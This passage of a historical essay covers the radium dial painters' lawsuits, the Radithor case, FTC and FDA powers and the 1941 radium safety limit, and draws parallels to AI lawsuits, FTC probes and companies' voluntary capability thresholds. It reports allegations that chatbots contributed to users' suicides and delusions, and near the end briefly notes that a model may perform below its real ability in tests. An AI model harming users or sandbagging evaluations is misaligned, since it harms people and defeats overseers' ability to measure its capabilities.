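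Forman found that the company had been "utterly ignorant" of the danger until 1924 and could not have had a duty to disclose a hazard that nobody knew about. He called the witnesses who supported Lind "very respectable authorities". They included Frederick Flinn, the company's consultant.

The ruling also praised the company for starting investigations in 1924 and cooperating with them, which is hard to reconcile with the company's treatment of the Drinkers' report. A full account of that episode might not have changed the result, because Irene La Porte had lost her right to sue two years before the Drinkers visited the plant. Nothing the company concealed in 1924 could have caused her to miss the deadline. A woman who left the plant in 1923 would have had a better argument, because the company was misrepresenting the report before her two-year deadline passed.

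Von Sochocky reportedly admitted that he had known of the injuries while the women still worked at the plant. This admission might have made the most difference, because it concerned the period Forman considered decisive, but von Sochocky died before he could repeat it under oath.

Forman also questioned, without deciding, whether Irene La Porte had acted with the reasonable diligence required of anyone who asks a court to excuse a delay. She had suspected radium poisoning since 1927. Forman noted that she had gone with friends who were receiving treatment to the offices of radium experts, and asked whether she should have had herself examined sooner. He then used her doctor's and dentist's failure to recognise the disease as evidence for the company. If they could not identify it in 1927, he asked, how could her employer have anticipated it ten years earlier?

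A discovery rule might not have solved this problem. The lawsuit of May 1932 would have been in time if the two years had started with Martland's diagnosis in October 1930, but more than two years late if they had started with her first suspicions in late 1927.

Forman was plainly uncomfortable with the outcome. He wrote that using the company's old methods in 1935 would be "not merely negligent but criminal". But he said he had no power to change a law written before anyone could foresee such a case, and he concluded that only legislation could protect people in future. DeVille and Steiner know of no suit or settlement after his ruling over work at the Orange plant.

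### Catherine Donohue and the Illinois cases

The Radium Dial Company employed the dial painters in Ottawa, a small town in Illinois. Erika Holst, a curator at the Illinois State Museum, writes that no local lawyer would oppose a company that provided so many jobs. Six former workers, including Inez Vallat and Catherine Donohue, hired a lawyer from Chicago.

Vallat claimed $50,000 under the state's Occupational Diseases Act of 1911, alleging that the company had let radium dust fill the air around her. The act's first section required employers to adopt "reasonable and approved devices, means or methods" for preventing disease, and an employee could sue for damages if the employer wilfully failed to comply.

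In April 1935 the state's highest court ruled that the first section was unconstitutionally vague. The judges asked who was supposed to approve the devices and what would make them reasonable. Two juries might reach opposite verdicts on identical equipment in the same factory. Vallat lost, and the court never considered whether radium had made her ill. The judges said that workers urgently needed protection, but that employers were entitled to know what the law required of them. The Illinois law was broad enough to include a new disease but too vague to be upheld, whereas New Jersey's list was so specific that it left one out.

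The Illinois legislature replaced its 1911 law in 1936. An employer could choose to pay compensation for any occupational disease, whether or not it had been negligent. If it chose not to, a sick worker could sue for negligence, and the employer could no longer argue that the worker had accepted the risk. Breaking a state health rule counted as negligence, which gave employers a clearer standard than the old law had.

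Donohue brought her claim under the 1911 law, as amended, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's *People ex rel. Radium Dial Co. v. Ryan* (1939). This suggests that her victory did not come from the 1936 Act, which people often credit for it. The 1935 decision had struck down only the part of the 1911 law that Vallat relied on. A second part sent some claims to the Industrial Commission, the state body that decided compensation cases. Donohue had left Radium Dial in August 1931, and the commission dated her disability to April 1934. She would have been too late under the 1936 Act, which required disablement within one year of the last exposure.

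Donohue's lawyer, Leonard Grossman, took no fee, according to Illinois Issues' *The Radium Girls*. At a hearing on 10 February 1938, she showed a box holding what she said were pieces of her jawbone. WNIJ, a public radio station, quotes a newspaper report that she weighed 71 pounds and collapsed when her doctor was asked about her chances of recovery. The hearing continued at her home.

Donohue won a pension of $277 a year, and the total due came to $5,661. The full commission confirmed the award on 6 July 1938, and she lived to hear of it. The Library of Congress (2019) records that she died on 27 July, the day after the company's lawyers filed their next appeal.

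To have a court review the award, Radium Dial had to post a $10,000 bond to guarantee payment if it lost. It said it could not afford one and asked the Illinois Supreme Court to let it appeal without it. It argued that the commission had never had power over the case, because Donohue had become disabled after leaving her job, and that the bond therefore denied it a constitutional right. On 15 June 1939 the court refused. The law already required employers to prove that they could pay compensation, to provide security or to take out insurance. The court presumed that Radium Dial had complied, so the company could hardly claim to be unable to guarantee $10,000.

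The company appealed again. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Radium Dial Co. v. Ryan*, "for want of a substantial federal question" on 23 October 1939, 15 months after Donohue's death.

Donohue's award showed that a dial painter could prove radium poisoning to an official body and win. But the higher courts ruled only on the bond, so they set no precedent on what causes radium disease or how long after leaving a job a worker may claim. It is unclear how quickly the award helped others. WNIJ reports that four more women won damages in 1938, but Radium Dial told the court in 1939 that several similar cases were still pending.

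### Lawsuits over chatbots

The dial painters' lawsuits produced settlements and publicity long before they produced a ruling. At least two women had sued U.S. Radium by June 1925, but the first definitive decision on the limitation period came more than ten years later. Legislators moved faster, but their first measure was narrow. In 1926, more than a year before Berry filed his famous suit, New Jersey added radium necrosis to its list of compensable diseases. If lawsuits over AI injuries follow this order, publicity, private settlements and narrow statutes will come long before courts decide who is liable.

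The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases started in a better position than the dial painters. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after her son Sewell Setzer killed himself. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. Florida and California generally allow two years for a wrongful-death suit, the same period New Jersey gave the dial painters, and both families filed with more than a year to spare. They had read the chatbot conversations and knew which company to blame. Lawyers who already specialised in suing social media companies were willing to take such cases.

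Like Berry, these lawyers had to fit a new kind of injury into an existing legal category. They relied heavily on product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. But a chatbot produces words, and courts have usually been reluctant to treat words and ideas as products. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the Constitution.

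This decision counts against the radium prediction, because Garcia had an important legal ruling before she had a settlement. But the ruling was preliminary. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other judges were free to rule differently. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states. No jury had decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death, so the companies, like U.S. Radium in 1928, avoided a verdict that other families could have used.

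In its November 2025 answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. It said that Adam had shown signs of suicidal thinking for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use. The argument about his earlier suicidal thinking resembles the claim by U.S. Radium's president, Arthur Roeder, that some of his workers had been in poor health when he hired them. Martland could answer Roeder by measuring radium in bone. The Raines had no such test, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another person's suicide. The argument about terms of use is close to the old defence that an injured worker had been careless. Compensation laws abolished the carelessness defence for injuries at work, but defendants can still use it in many other lawsuits.

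Publicity seems to have encouraged more claims, as it did in 1928. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had killed themselves, and the other three concerned users who said ChatGPT had caused delusions or other psychological harm.

California's legislature also acted before any of these cases reached a verdict. SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and it gives people injured by a violation a new right to sue for damages. Like New Jersey's 1926 amendment on radium, SB 243 is an early and limited statute, but it gives injured people more help. The 1926 amendment named a disease but kept a deadline that most victims could not meet.

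A company would also find it harder to remove an experienced opposing lawyer the way U.S. Radium removed Berry, because the American Bar Association's model rules forbid settlements that restrict a lawyer's right to represent other clients. But the rule may not have ended the practice, which DeVille and Steiner still described in 1997 as an important tactic for defendants.

The limitation period is likely to matter more for AI injuries that develop slowly. A user who comes to depend on a chatbot over several years may, like Irene La Porte, suspect the cause of an injury long before a doctor confirms it. Under a discovery rule, a court would have to decide whether that suspicion was enough to start the limitation period, and the user's conversations with the chatbot could show when the suspicion began.

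## How radium tonics were taken off the market

Lawsuits could at best compensate people whom radium had already injured. Stopping the national trade in radium drinks fell mainly to the federal government, which in the 1920s could not ban such drugs just for being dangerous. Two agencies had partial powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) policed the labels on medicines, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policed unfair competition between businesses. Both eventually had to deal with Radithor, a radioactive water that William Bailey sold from East Orange, New Jersey.

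### What Eben Byers drank

Radithor was distilled water containing radium and mesothorium. According to ORAU's *Radithor (ca. 1928)*, Bailey guaranteed at least one microcurie of each per bottle and offered $1,000 to anyone who could prove that a bottle held less, which nobody ever did. He sold more than 400,000 bottles between 1925 and 1930 at a dollar each. The FTC alleged that he bought the concentrated solution from U.S. Radium and only diluted it, though ORAU names a different New Jersey supplier.

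His best-known customer was Eben Byers, a Pittsburgh industrialist and former national amateur golf champion. Byers hurt his arm in 1927 when he fell out of a train berth, and his physiotherapist, Charles Moyar, prescribed Radithor. Time reported that it eased the pain, and that Byers sent cases to his friends and gave some to one of his horses. Byers started drinking it in December 1927, averaged three bottles a day for two years, and stopped in 1930 when his teeth began to fall out.

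Three bottles a day for two years comes to about 2,190 bottles, but other estimates are lower. An FTC witness, evidently Byers himself, testified to drinking about 1,300, and two investigators who reported on his autopsy estimated about 1,400. Scientists exhumed Byers in 1965, and Argonne, the national laboratory that studied people with radium in their bodies, calculated from his remains that 349 microcuries of radium-226 had entered his blood. If he absorbed a fifth of the radium he drank, he swallowed 1,745 microcuries.

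| Basis of estimate | Bottles, at one microcurie of radium-226 each |
|---|---|
| FTC testimony | 1,300 |
| Autopsy report | 1,400 |
| Argonne's calculation from his remains | 1,745 |
| Three a day for two years | 2,190 |

The highest figure, 2,190 microcuries, fits his remains surprisingly well. If a fifth of that reached his blood, he absorbed 438 microcuries. By the formula from the Illinois hospital patients, an average of about 1.4 per cent of each day's absorbed dose would still have been in his body when he died on 31 March 1932. That gives 6.0 microcuries, and his exhumed remains contained 6.1, or 61 times the 1941 limit. The close match is partly luck, because people absorb different amounts and the bottles may have held more radium than Bailey guaranteed. They probably did hold more mesothorium than he guaranteed, since Argonne calculated that 600 microcuries of it had reached Byers's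 blood, which implies that Byers swallowed about 3,000.

Byers drank 21 bottles a week, at a cost of $21, and so swallowed at least 42 microcuries of radium and mesothorium combined. This was roughly the dose that the women in Orange had received at work, since Hoffman estimated a dial painter's weekly intake at 15 to 125 micrograms.

Few customers can have drunk as much Radithor as Byers. Argonne describes a case of 30 bottles as a month's supply, so 400,000 bottles would have given about 1,100 people one bottle a day for a year. Someone who finished a single case would have absorbed about 6 microcuries of radium and had less than 0.1 microcuries left in their body five years later. This may help explain why doctors linked so few deaths to Radithor, although they could easily have missed others. Time named only one other victim, Byers's friend Mary Hill, who had died the previous autumn.

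### What the FDA could do

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 treated a medicine as adulterated if it was weaker than its seller claimed, and as misbranded if its label was false or misleading. Radithor was neither, because it contained the radium that Bailey promised. A rival who sold plain water as radium water would have broken the law. Like the AMA's 1916 minimum for radon water, the Act protected buyers from products that were too weak but not from those that were too strong.

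A 1912 amendment also prohibited false claims of a cure, but only on the package or in the material inside it, and the government had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. Bailey made his claims in booklets and circulars. Daugherty explains in an article for the History Channel's website that the FDA could not stop the sale of his tonic because none of these claims appeared on the packaging.

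In 1902, after 13 children in St Louis died from contaminated diphtheria antitoxin, Congress required makers of vaccines and antitoxins to get a federal licence. The law did not apply to radium water, and nobody had to show a federal official that a new drug was safe before selling it.

### The obesity cure that limited the FTC

The FTC could act against Bailey's booklets. The 1914 law that created it prohibited "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC argued that a seller who lied in advertisements took customers from honest competitors. But this meant that the law protected competitors, and whether the product had poisoned a customer was legally irrelevant.

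The Supreme Court enforced that distinction in *FTC v. Raladam Co* (1931), a case about an obesity cure. The FTC had ordered the Raladam Company to stop calling its product scientific and to stop recommending it as a remedy without a warning that it was unsafe except under medical direction. The Court accepted that the evidence supported the FTC on the danger, but on 25 May it held that the FTC had no jurisdiction. For the FTC to act, a practice had to be unfair and stopping it had to be in the public interest, but the FTC also had to show that the practice substantially injured competition or clearly threatened to.

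By this reasoning, the FTC would have the most trouble in a market where every seller lied, because it would have no honest competitor to protect. The trade in radioactive water was close to being such a market.

Other companies noticed that the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could be challenged. According to the FTC's annual report for 1932, the seller of a laxative advertised for obesity responded to a complaint by arguing that the FTC had no jurisdiction. Courts could also overturn the FTC's orders on other grounds. The Federal Trade Commission (1933) listed four cases from March to December 1931 in which a company had challenged an order or the FTC had asked a court to enforce one. Appeals courts overturned two of the orders, and the other two cases ended when the companies agreed to comply.

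### The case against Bailey

The FTC issued its complaint against Bailey and his company on 5 February 1930. It disputed his claim that alpha rays were harmless, and stated that radium or mesothorium taken by mouth was "destructive and poisonous". It also alleged that Radithor neither cured nor relieved any of the more than 160 conditions listed in Bailey's booklet, including acidosis and wrinkles. According to the complaint, Bailey had published his own books under other people's names, and the work at his "laboratories" consisted of adding water to a solution.

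The FTC issued its complaint against Bailey before Byers fell ill, though people often tell the story as if his illness had started the case. *Time* dated his first jaw pains to about the autumn of 1930, more than six months after the complaint. The FTC's *American Radium Products Company* (1933) dates a complaint against another radium business to 30 January 1930, six days before Bailey's. The FTC probably relied on what doctors had learned from the dial painters.

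Byers later became an important witness in the FTC's case. Bailey filed an answer in March 1930, and an examiner began taking testimony. In September 1931 Robert Winn, the FTC's attorney, visited Byers at his house on Long Island. Surgeons had removed most of his lower jaw and all of his upper jaw except two front teeth, and he could hardly speak. Byers testified about the bottles he had drunk, and his physician testified that radium had destroyed his jaw. On 29 September Bailey asked to withdraw his answer and said he would not contest the case.

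Bailey was giving up what may have been a good defence. The FTC had alleged that he competed with sellers of similar preparations, but under the Raladam decision, issued four months earlier, it would also have had to show that his advertising hurt them. He may have wanted to avoid the publicity of a fight. He also had little to lose if, as ORAU's evidence suggests, his company had closed by early 1931.

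The FTC issued its order on 19 December 1931, without findings of fact, as its rules allowed in an uncontested case. The order contained eleven prohibitions, but none barred Bailey from selling Radithor. He could no longer claim that it was harmless, that it relieved any of the listed conditions, or that its alpha rays were not destructive. He also could not publish doctors' praise for it unless they had used it themselves, sell books under false authorship, or call his business a laboratory.

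Bailey could therefore have sold the same dose in the same bottle under a plain company name, as long as he made no claims about its effects. The FTC's order did not require a warning, and it let him quote doctors on the value of radioactive treatment in general if he stated that they were not writing about Radithor. The order imposed no fine, and if he had disobeyed it, the FTC would have had to ask an appeals court to enforce it.

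The order also covered only one product, the water "heretofore known as Radithor". In the early 1930s Bailey ran three more companies that sold radioactive products to the public: Adrenoray, Bioray and Thoronator. They did not last long, which he blamed on the Depression. The FDA acted against him in 1937, over claims that his non-radioactive tablets of compressed seaweed relieved 32 conditions.

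The FTC has written similar orders about AI. In September 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised an online "robot lawyer", of never having tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence, but let it keep selling the service. But the FTC's 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, prohibited the company from selling any review-writing service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set that order aside, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation.

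### What ended the trade

Radithor had probably left the market before the FTC's order, and certainly before Byers died. The long case may have discouraged Bailey, and so may the Depression, since few people could spend a dollar a day on radium water. The two effects are hard to separate. In the other radium case, the FTC issued its order on 29 October 1932, almost three years after the complaint.

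In 1932, the AMA withdrew the acceptance of radium for internal use that it had granted in 1914. Time reported that the AMA's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry had also withdrawn approval of devices for making water radioactive. Manufacturers who had advertised the AMA's acceptance lost a selling point, and doctors learned that their profession no longer supported the treatment. But the withdrawals had no legal force, so doctors could ignore them.

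Dr. Moyar insisted that Byers had died of blood diseases that had caused gout. He said he had taken as much radium water as Byers and was active and healthy at 51. Time named six other physicians who had used Radithor. By April 1932 few people were still drinking radioactive water on medical advice, and experts worried more about customers who bought it for themselves. One was Jimmy Walker, the mayor of New York, who used a device that put radon into his water three times a day and told reporters he would not stop.

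Frederick Flinn, who had once assured dial painters that they were healthy, was one of the experts warning the public. He now calculated that Byers's bones held 36 micrograms of radium and that 10 was a fatal quantity. The 1933 autopsy report gave an even higher total, 74 microcuries. Scientists measured only 6.1 microcuries in 1965. Mesothorium, most of which had decayed by then, can account for perhaps 5 or 6 microcuries of the difference, so the early measurements were probably much too high, although radium poisoning did kill him.

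Bailey had drunk his product too. He died of bladder cancer in 1949, and when scientists exhumed him in 1970 they found 1.1 microcuries of radium, eleven times the 1941 limit. He had been convicted of fraud and had falsely claimed to hold a doctorate, but he seems to have believed in radium. That belief would have made it harder for an official who had to prove that he intended to defraud anyone.

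### Why the 1938 law passed

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act became law on 25 June 1938, more than six years after Byers died, and an event unrelated to radium got it through Congress. Byers's death is still often credited with leading Congress to regulate medicines. *The Great Radium Scandal* (Macklis, 1993) claims more cautiously that the scandal helped to bring in modern standards for radioactive isotopes.

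FDA officials used Radithor in their campaign to persuade Congress that the 1906 law was inadequate. They included it in an exhibition of products that were legal under that law, along with Banbar, a worthless diabetes treatment, and Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. Eleanor Roosevelt toured the exhibition in 1933, and a reporter with her called it the "American Chamber of Horrors". It later went on display at the White House and the Chicago World's Fair.

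But Radithor was one of many examples in the exhibition, much of which was about groceries. FDA's *The American Chamber of Horrors* describes egg noodles in deceptive packages, boxes with false bottoms, and jars of chicken with the dark meat hidden behind the label. Some companies changed their products just to get them removed from the display. The bill spent five years in Congress.

In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, that it hoped would appeal to children. It had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and had not tested the mixture. FDA's *Part II* puts the deaths at over 100, many of them children. The 1906 law did not prohibit selling a poisonous medicine, so the FDA had to seize the bottles for a false label. The product was called Elixir Sulfanilamide, but an elixir was supposed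 to contain alcohol and this one contained none. If the company had called it a solution, the FDA would have had no legal reason to seize it.

The public outcry sped up the bill and also changed it. Under the new law, a manufacturer had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA also gained power over cosmetics and medical devices, and the right to inspect factories and seek court injunctions. Sellers had to give adequate directions for safe use, and the law prohibited drugs that were dangerous when taken as the label recommended. This last rule would have applied to Radithor, which harmed people who followed its instructions.

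The two disasters differed in ways that probably mattered to Congress. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed within weeks, its victims included children, and nobody could seriously dispute the cause. Byers took years to die, and his own physiotherapist denied that radium was responsible. Radium may still have had some influence. *Substance of the sun*, a history of radium medicines, concludes that the dial painters' case and Byers's death damaged radium's reputation, and that the stronger laws of the late 1930s then helped remove the remaining products. But Congress probably would not have acted on radium alone, since it had known about Byers for five years without doing so.

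Congress expanded the FTC's powers in a separate law, the Wheeler-Lea Act of March 1938. It added "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" to the FTC's jurisdiction, so the FTC could act against practices that harmed customers even if they didn't harm competitors. It also gave the FTC specific authority over false advertising of food, drugs, devices and cosmetics. Raladam was still fighting the FTC at the time. An appeals court refused to enforce another FTC order against the company, partly because of the 1931 decision, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Federal Trade Commission v. Raladam Co* (Black, 1942).

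### The FTC and the AI companies

If AI follows the radium pattern, agencies will first address its dangers by using their powers over false claims. They will get new powers only after a disaster, possibly one involving another product. The DoNotPay case fits the first part of this pattern well, but the FTC's later investigations have examined more than companies' claims.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. They included OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies. The FTC asked how they tested and monitored the chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they told users and parents. Some questions concerned advertising and disclosure, but the main subject was whether the chatbots hurt people. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct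 studies, which it can use without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC can consider injury because the 1938 law covers "unfair" practices. A practice is now unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The FTC could use this definition against a dangerous product even if the seller had made no false claims, which it could not do against Bailey in 1931.

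The FTC began a broader investigation in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026), the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

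A subpoena does not mean charges will follow, but the investigation could affect the companies more than the 1931 order affected Bailey, who only had to change what he said. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how its models are designed.

Documents about safeguards could support either a deception case or an unfairness case. If a company published a safety commitment and did not keep it, the FTC could call the commitment deceptive, much as it objected to Bailey calling Radithor harmless. Deception is probably easier to prove, because the FTC would only have to compare the promise with the company's conduct. But the risk of a deception charge also gives companies a reason not to publish detailed commitments. To act against a company that made no commitments, the FTC would have to prove unfairness, including substantial injury, which is harder when the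 harm is slow or scattered.

The prediction about new powers has been less accurate. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, both without an AI disaster on the scale of Elixir Sulfanilamide. California's law on companion chatbots did follow a small number of deaths that families had linked to chatbots. But legislators were responding to the product they went on to regulate and did not need a scandal about a different one.

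The Take It Down Act of May 2025 also gave the FTC a new power over one AI harm. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The act followed publicity about teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. It covers only such images, and the FTC was still relying on the 1938 wording of the FTC Act in its investigations of chatbots and frontier developers.

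## How a maximum safe amount was set

The laws of 1938 governed what companies could sell to the public but did not set how much radium a factory worker could safely carry in her body. The federal government had not yet adopted a figure. The Public Health Service had called a conference on radium ten years earlier, but companies were free to ignore it.

### The conference of December 1928

The one-day conference took place in Washington on 20 December 1928. Coursey, drawing on the historian Claudia Clark, writes that the Service was reluctant to confront a lucrative industry over working conditions. But the public had followed the five women's lawsuit that spring, and Alice Hamilton was pressing for federal action. Radium industry leaders attended, along with Hamilton, Harrison Martland, Frederick Flinn and officials from the Department of Labor, the Bureau of Mines and the Bureau of Standards.

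The conference planned two committees, one to write a code of safe practice and the other to consider rules for the workforce. The Surgeon General placed them under the Public Health Service's industrial hygiene office. Their work disappointed the campaigners who had asked for it, but it led to a Public Health Service survey of dial painters, which seven scientists helped to design. Two of them, the chemists Samuel Lind and Herman Schlundt, had consulted for the radium industry. The seven also included Martland and Gioacchino Failla, a physicist at Memorial Hospital in New York. A month before the conference, U.S. Radium had tried once more to show that the five women carried no radium. Failla had helped with the measurements and found that all five were radioactive.

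### The survey of 1929 and 1930

Two Public Health Service physicists, James Ives and Fred Knowles, led the survey from June 1929 to March 1930. The investigators examined hundreds of radium workers and a comparison group who had never worked with radium. They divided the workers into those who started before 1 January 1927 and those who started later, because they thought lip-pointing had largely stopped by that date. The tests included a physical examination, blood counts, a gamma-ray reading and a breath test. Failla helped calibrate the gamma-ray instrument by putting tubes with a known amount of radon inside a corpse, to find out what reading a given amount in a human body would produce.

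The highest amount was 11.3 micrograms in the earlier group and 3.5 in the later group. People who had worked with radium for longer tended to have more of it. Both groups tended to have fewer red blood cells and less haemoglobin than the comparison group, though the published report did not include the supporting data.

The 3.5 micrograms should have worried the industry more than the 11.3, because the worker who carried it had been in the trade for at most a little over three years and had started after many plants had banned lip-pointing. Either some painters were still using their lips, or they were taking in a lot of radium from dust and dirty hands. The investigators made 28 recommendations for reducing the hazard. The Public Health Service released a preliminary summary in 1931 but did not publish the full results until the autumn of 1933.

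The survey could not have supported a limit as low as the 0.1 micrograms set in 1941. Its gamma-ray readings had a "probable error" of 0.3 micrograms, meaning about half of them would be off by more than that. Ives and Knowles could identify a worker with several micrograms in her bones, but they could not reliably tell a worker at the 1941 limit from one with no radium.

### How Robley Evans measured a living body

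Eben Byers's death led indirectly to better instruments. Los Angeles had many makers of radium cures, and in 1932 the county health department asked Robert Millikan, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, for advice about them. According to the Health Physics Society Newsletter's *Robley Evans in the Wild West* (1996), Millikan introduced the department's representative to a graduate student, Robley Evans, and told the representative to do whatever Evans said. Evans became interested in how the body handles radium and whether doctors could make it leave faster. To test a treatment, he had to measure small changes in the amount of radium in a patient's body.

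Evans moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1934 and began working with Joseph Aub of Harvard Medical School. One of Aub's patients was a Boston woman who had received radium injections for arthritis. Evans used a Geiger counter, which registers gamma rays one at a time, and later doubled its sensitivity by building the tube with a copper screen.

Evans bent the patient into an arc centred on the counter, so that every part of the body was one metre from it. The reading depended on three unknowns besides the amount of radium: how deep it lay, how much of the radiation the body absorbed, and how strongly the counter responded. He therefore took four readings. The first two, with the patient facing the counter and then facing away, indicated the depth. For the third he placed a known quantity of radium behind the patient, and for the fourth he left it there and removed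 the patient. The difference between the third and fourth readings gave the absorption, and the fourth also calibrated the counter.

Because this method missed exhaled radon, Evans measured that separately and added the two measurements. Coursey thinks more experienced physicists could have worked this out earlier, but they were busy with cosmic rays, medical physics and industry contracts.

### From breath to body burden

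A factory could not take four Geiger readings of every employee, but it could collect breath samples. *Radium in the Healing Arts and in Industry* (Terrill, Ingraham and Moeller, 1954) gave the conversion then in use from radon in the breath to radium in the body. One micromicrocurie (a millionth of a microcurie) of radon in a litre of breath corresponded to about 0.1 microcuries of radium.

The physics behind that figure is simple enough to check:

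- A body with 0.1 microcuries of radium produces 3,700 atoms of radon a second.
- People who have carried radium for many years exhale about 63 per cent of their radon, according to the value that *Radium in Humans* treats as standard. That is about 140,000 atoms a minute.
- A person at rest breathes out roughly eight litres a minute, so each litre contains about 17,500 radon atoms.
- Radon has a half-life of 3.8 days, so about two of those atoms decay each minute. Two decays a minute is almost exactly one micromicrocurie.

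Suppose a dial painter's breath contained three micromicrocuries of radon per litre. By this rule she had 0.3 microcuries of radium in her body, three times the limit. But people exhale between 37 and 75 per cent of their radon, so her true burden could have been between 0.25 and 0.51 microcuries. The rule worked well enough for deciding whom to move to other work, but a careful estimate for one person also needed the gamma-ray reading.

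Breath samples could give inaccurate readings. Martinez and colleagues describe a woman who began painting dials in Ottawa, Illinois, in 1923, when she was 15. In 1974, scientists estimated her radium burden at 1.17 microcuries. By then, an operation for cancer near her ear had paralysed part of her face, which may have made the breath reading too low, according to a note in her file.

### Nine men and 27 patients

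By 1940 the United States was preparing for war and needed luminous dials for aircraft, ships and gun sights. Captain Charles Stephenson of the Navy urged Evans to establish safety standards and pressed the Bureau of Standards to take charge of the work. The Bureau formed a nine-man committee under its physicist Leon Curtiss. The members included Evans, Martland, Failla and representatives of the Navy, the Department of Labor and the radium industry.

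Flinn was a member too. In 1926 he had published his denial that dial painting was dangerous. The next year he described a Connecticut dial painter who had broken her thigh bone by tripping, without falling, and in 1928 he conceded in print that "radioactive material is at the bottom of the trouble". Martland objected that Flinn wrote as if nobody had suspected radium before.

Evans and his colleagues had by then made dependable measurements on 27 people. *Radium in Humans* gives the results that the committee reviewed.

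| People | Radium still in the body (microcuries) | Condition | Compared with the limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 or less | No symptoms | Up to 5 times |
| 20 | 1.2 to 23 | Symptoms | 12 to 230 times |

None of the 27 people had between 0.5 and 1.2 microcuries of radium in their bodies. Evans proposed a limit of 0.1 microcuries, a twelfth of the lowest amount found in an injured person, though the committee could have set it just under 0.5.

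The real margin was more than twelvefold. The committee meant the limit as a ceiling that a worker should never exceed, but the injured people had carried radium for 20 years or more and had already excreted most of it. By the formula from the Illinois hospital patients, someone who still had 1.2 microcuries 20 years after a single dose would have had about 5.7 after one year, or 57 times the limit. In a more extreme case, scientists calculated from the Ottawa dial painter's 1.17 microcuries that about 274 had originally entered her blood.

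The committee needed this margin because it had little evidence of safety. Even if a third of all people with up to 0.5 microcuries eventually fell ill, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that all seven people in a sample were well. Earlier proposals of 10 micrograms and 1 microgram as safe amounts were based on fewer cases and poorer measurements. Several of the injured people in Evans's group may well have been within the 10 microgram limit, and a person with 1 microgram would have had only slightly less radium than the injured person with the least.

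The 27 cases did not establish how much caution was enough, and a limit of 0.05 or 0.2 microcuries would have fitted them equally well. Evans later said that he had suggested a level at which members would feel "perfectly comfortable if ones own wife or daughter were the subject", then asked each of the other eight in turn whether he would be content with 0.1 microcuries. All of them were. The Health Physics Society Newsletter's columnist suspected this was a joke and looked up the members. All four whose details he could find had been married, and at least three had daughters.

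The committee did not mention this test in the published guidance. The test was a reasonable way to choose among limits when the evidence did not favor any one of them, and it required men with technical knowledge to imagine a risk to someone they loved. But nobody put the question to the dial painters, who were mostly women and would be taking the risk.

The National Bureau of Standards published the limit on 2 May 1941 in *Radioactive luminous compound. Safe handling of radioactive luminous compound*, better known as Handbook 27. The handbook had 15 pages and cost ten cents.

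The Navy's role suggests that an industry gets a safety limit when a powerful buyer needs production to continue, and that the limit is voluntary at first. The timing supports this, since public anger in 1928 had produced only a survey, while the Navy got a limit within about a year. But Evans did not publish his method for measuring the whole body until 1937. If the Navy had asked in 1930, the committee would have had neither the 27 cases nor an instrument that could check a limit of 0.1. The Navy probably determined when the committee met, but the committee needed Evans's work to produce a useful answer.

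### Limits that AI companies wrote for themselves

In AI, the sellers set the first limits. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy built on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the company would have to add safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds of their own. These limits were voluntary, as the history of radium would lead one to expect, but no large customer like the Navy had made them a condition of supply.

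The 1941 committee had 20 injured people to learn from when it set a maximum safe amount of radium. Anthropic had no victims to study when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It added them because its tests could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass killing.

Acting before anyone is hurt is clearly better, but it leaves the developer with no injuries to compare a limit against. The radium committee knew that its limit was a twelfth of the lowest amount found in an injured person. Nobody can calculate a similar margin for a biological weapons threshold, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it makes an attack likely. Measuring a model's ability is also less dependable than measuring the radiation from a skeleton, because a model may perform below its real ability in a test.

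A company can also change a limit it set for itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement criticised that November.

### What changed in the factories

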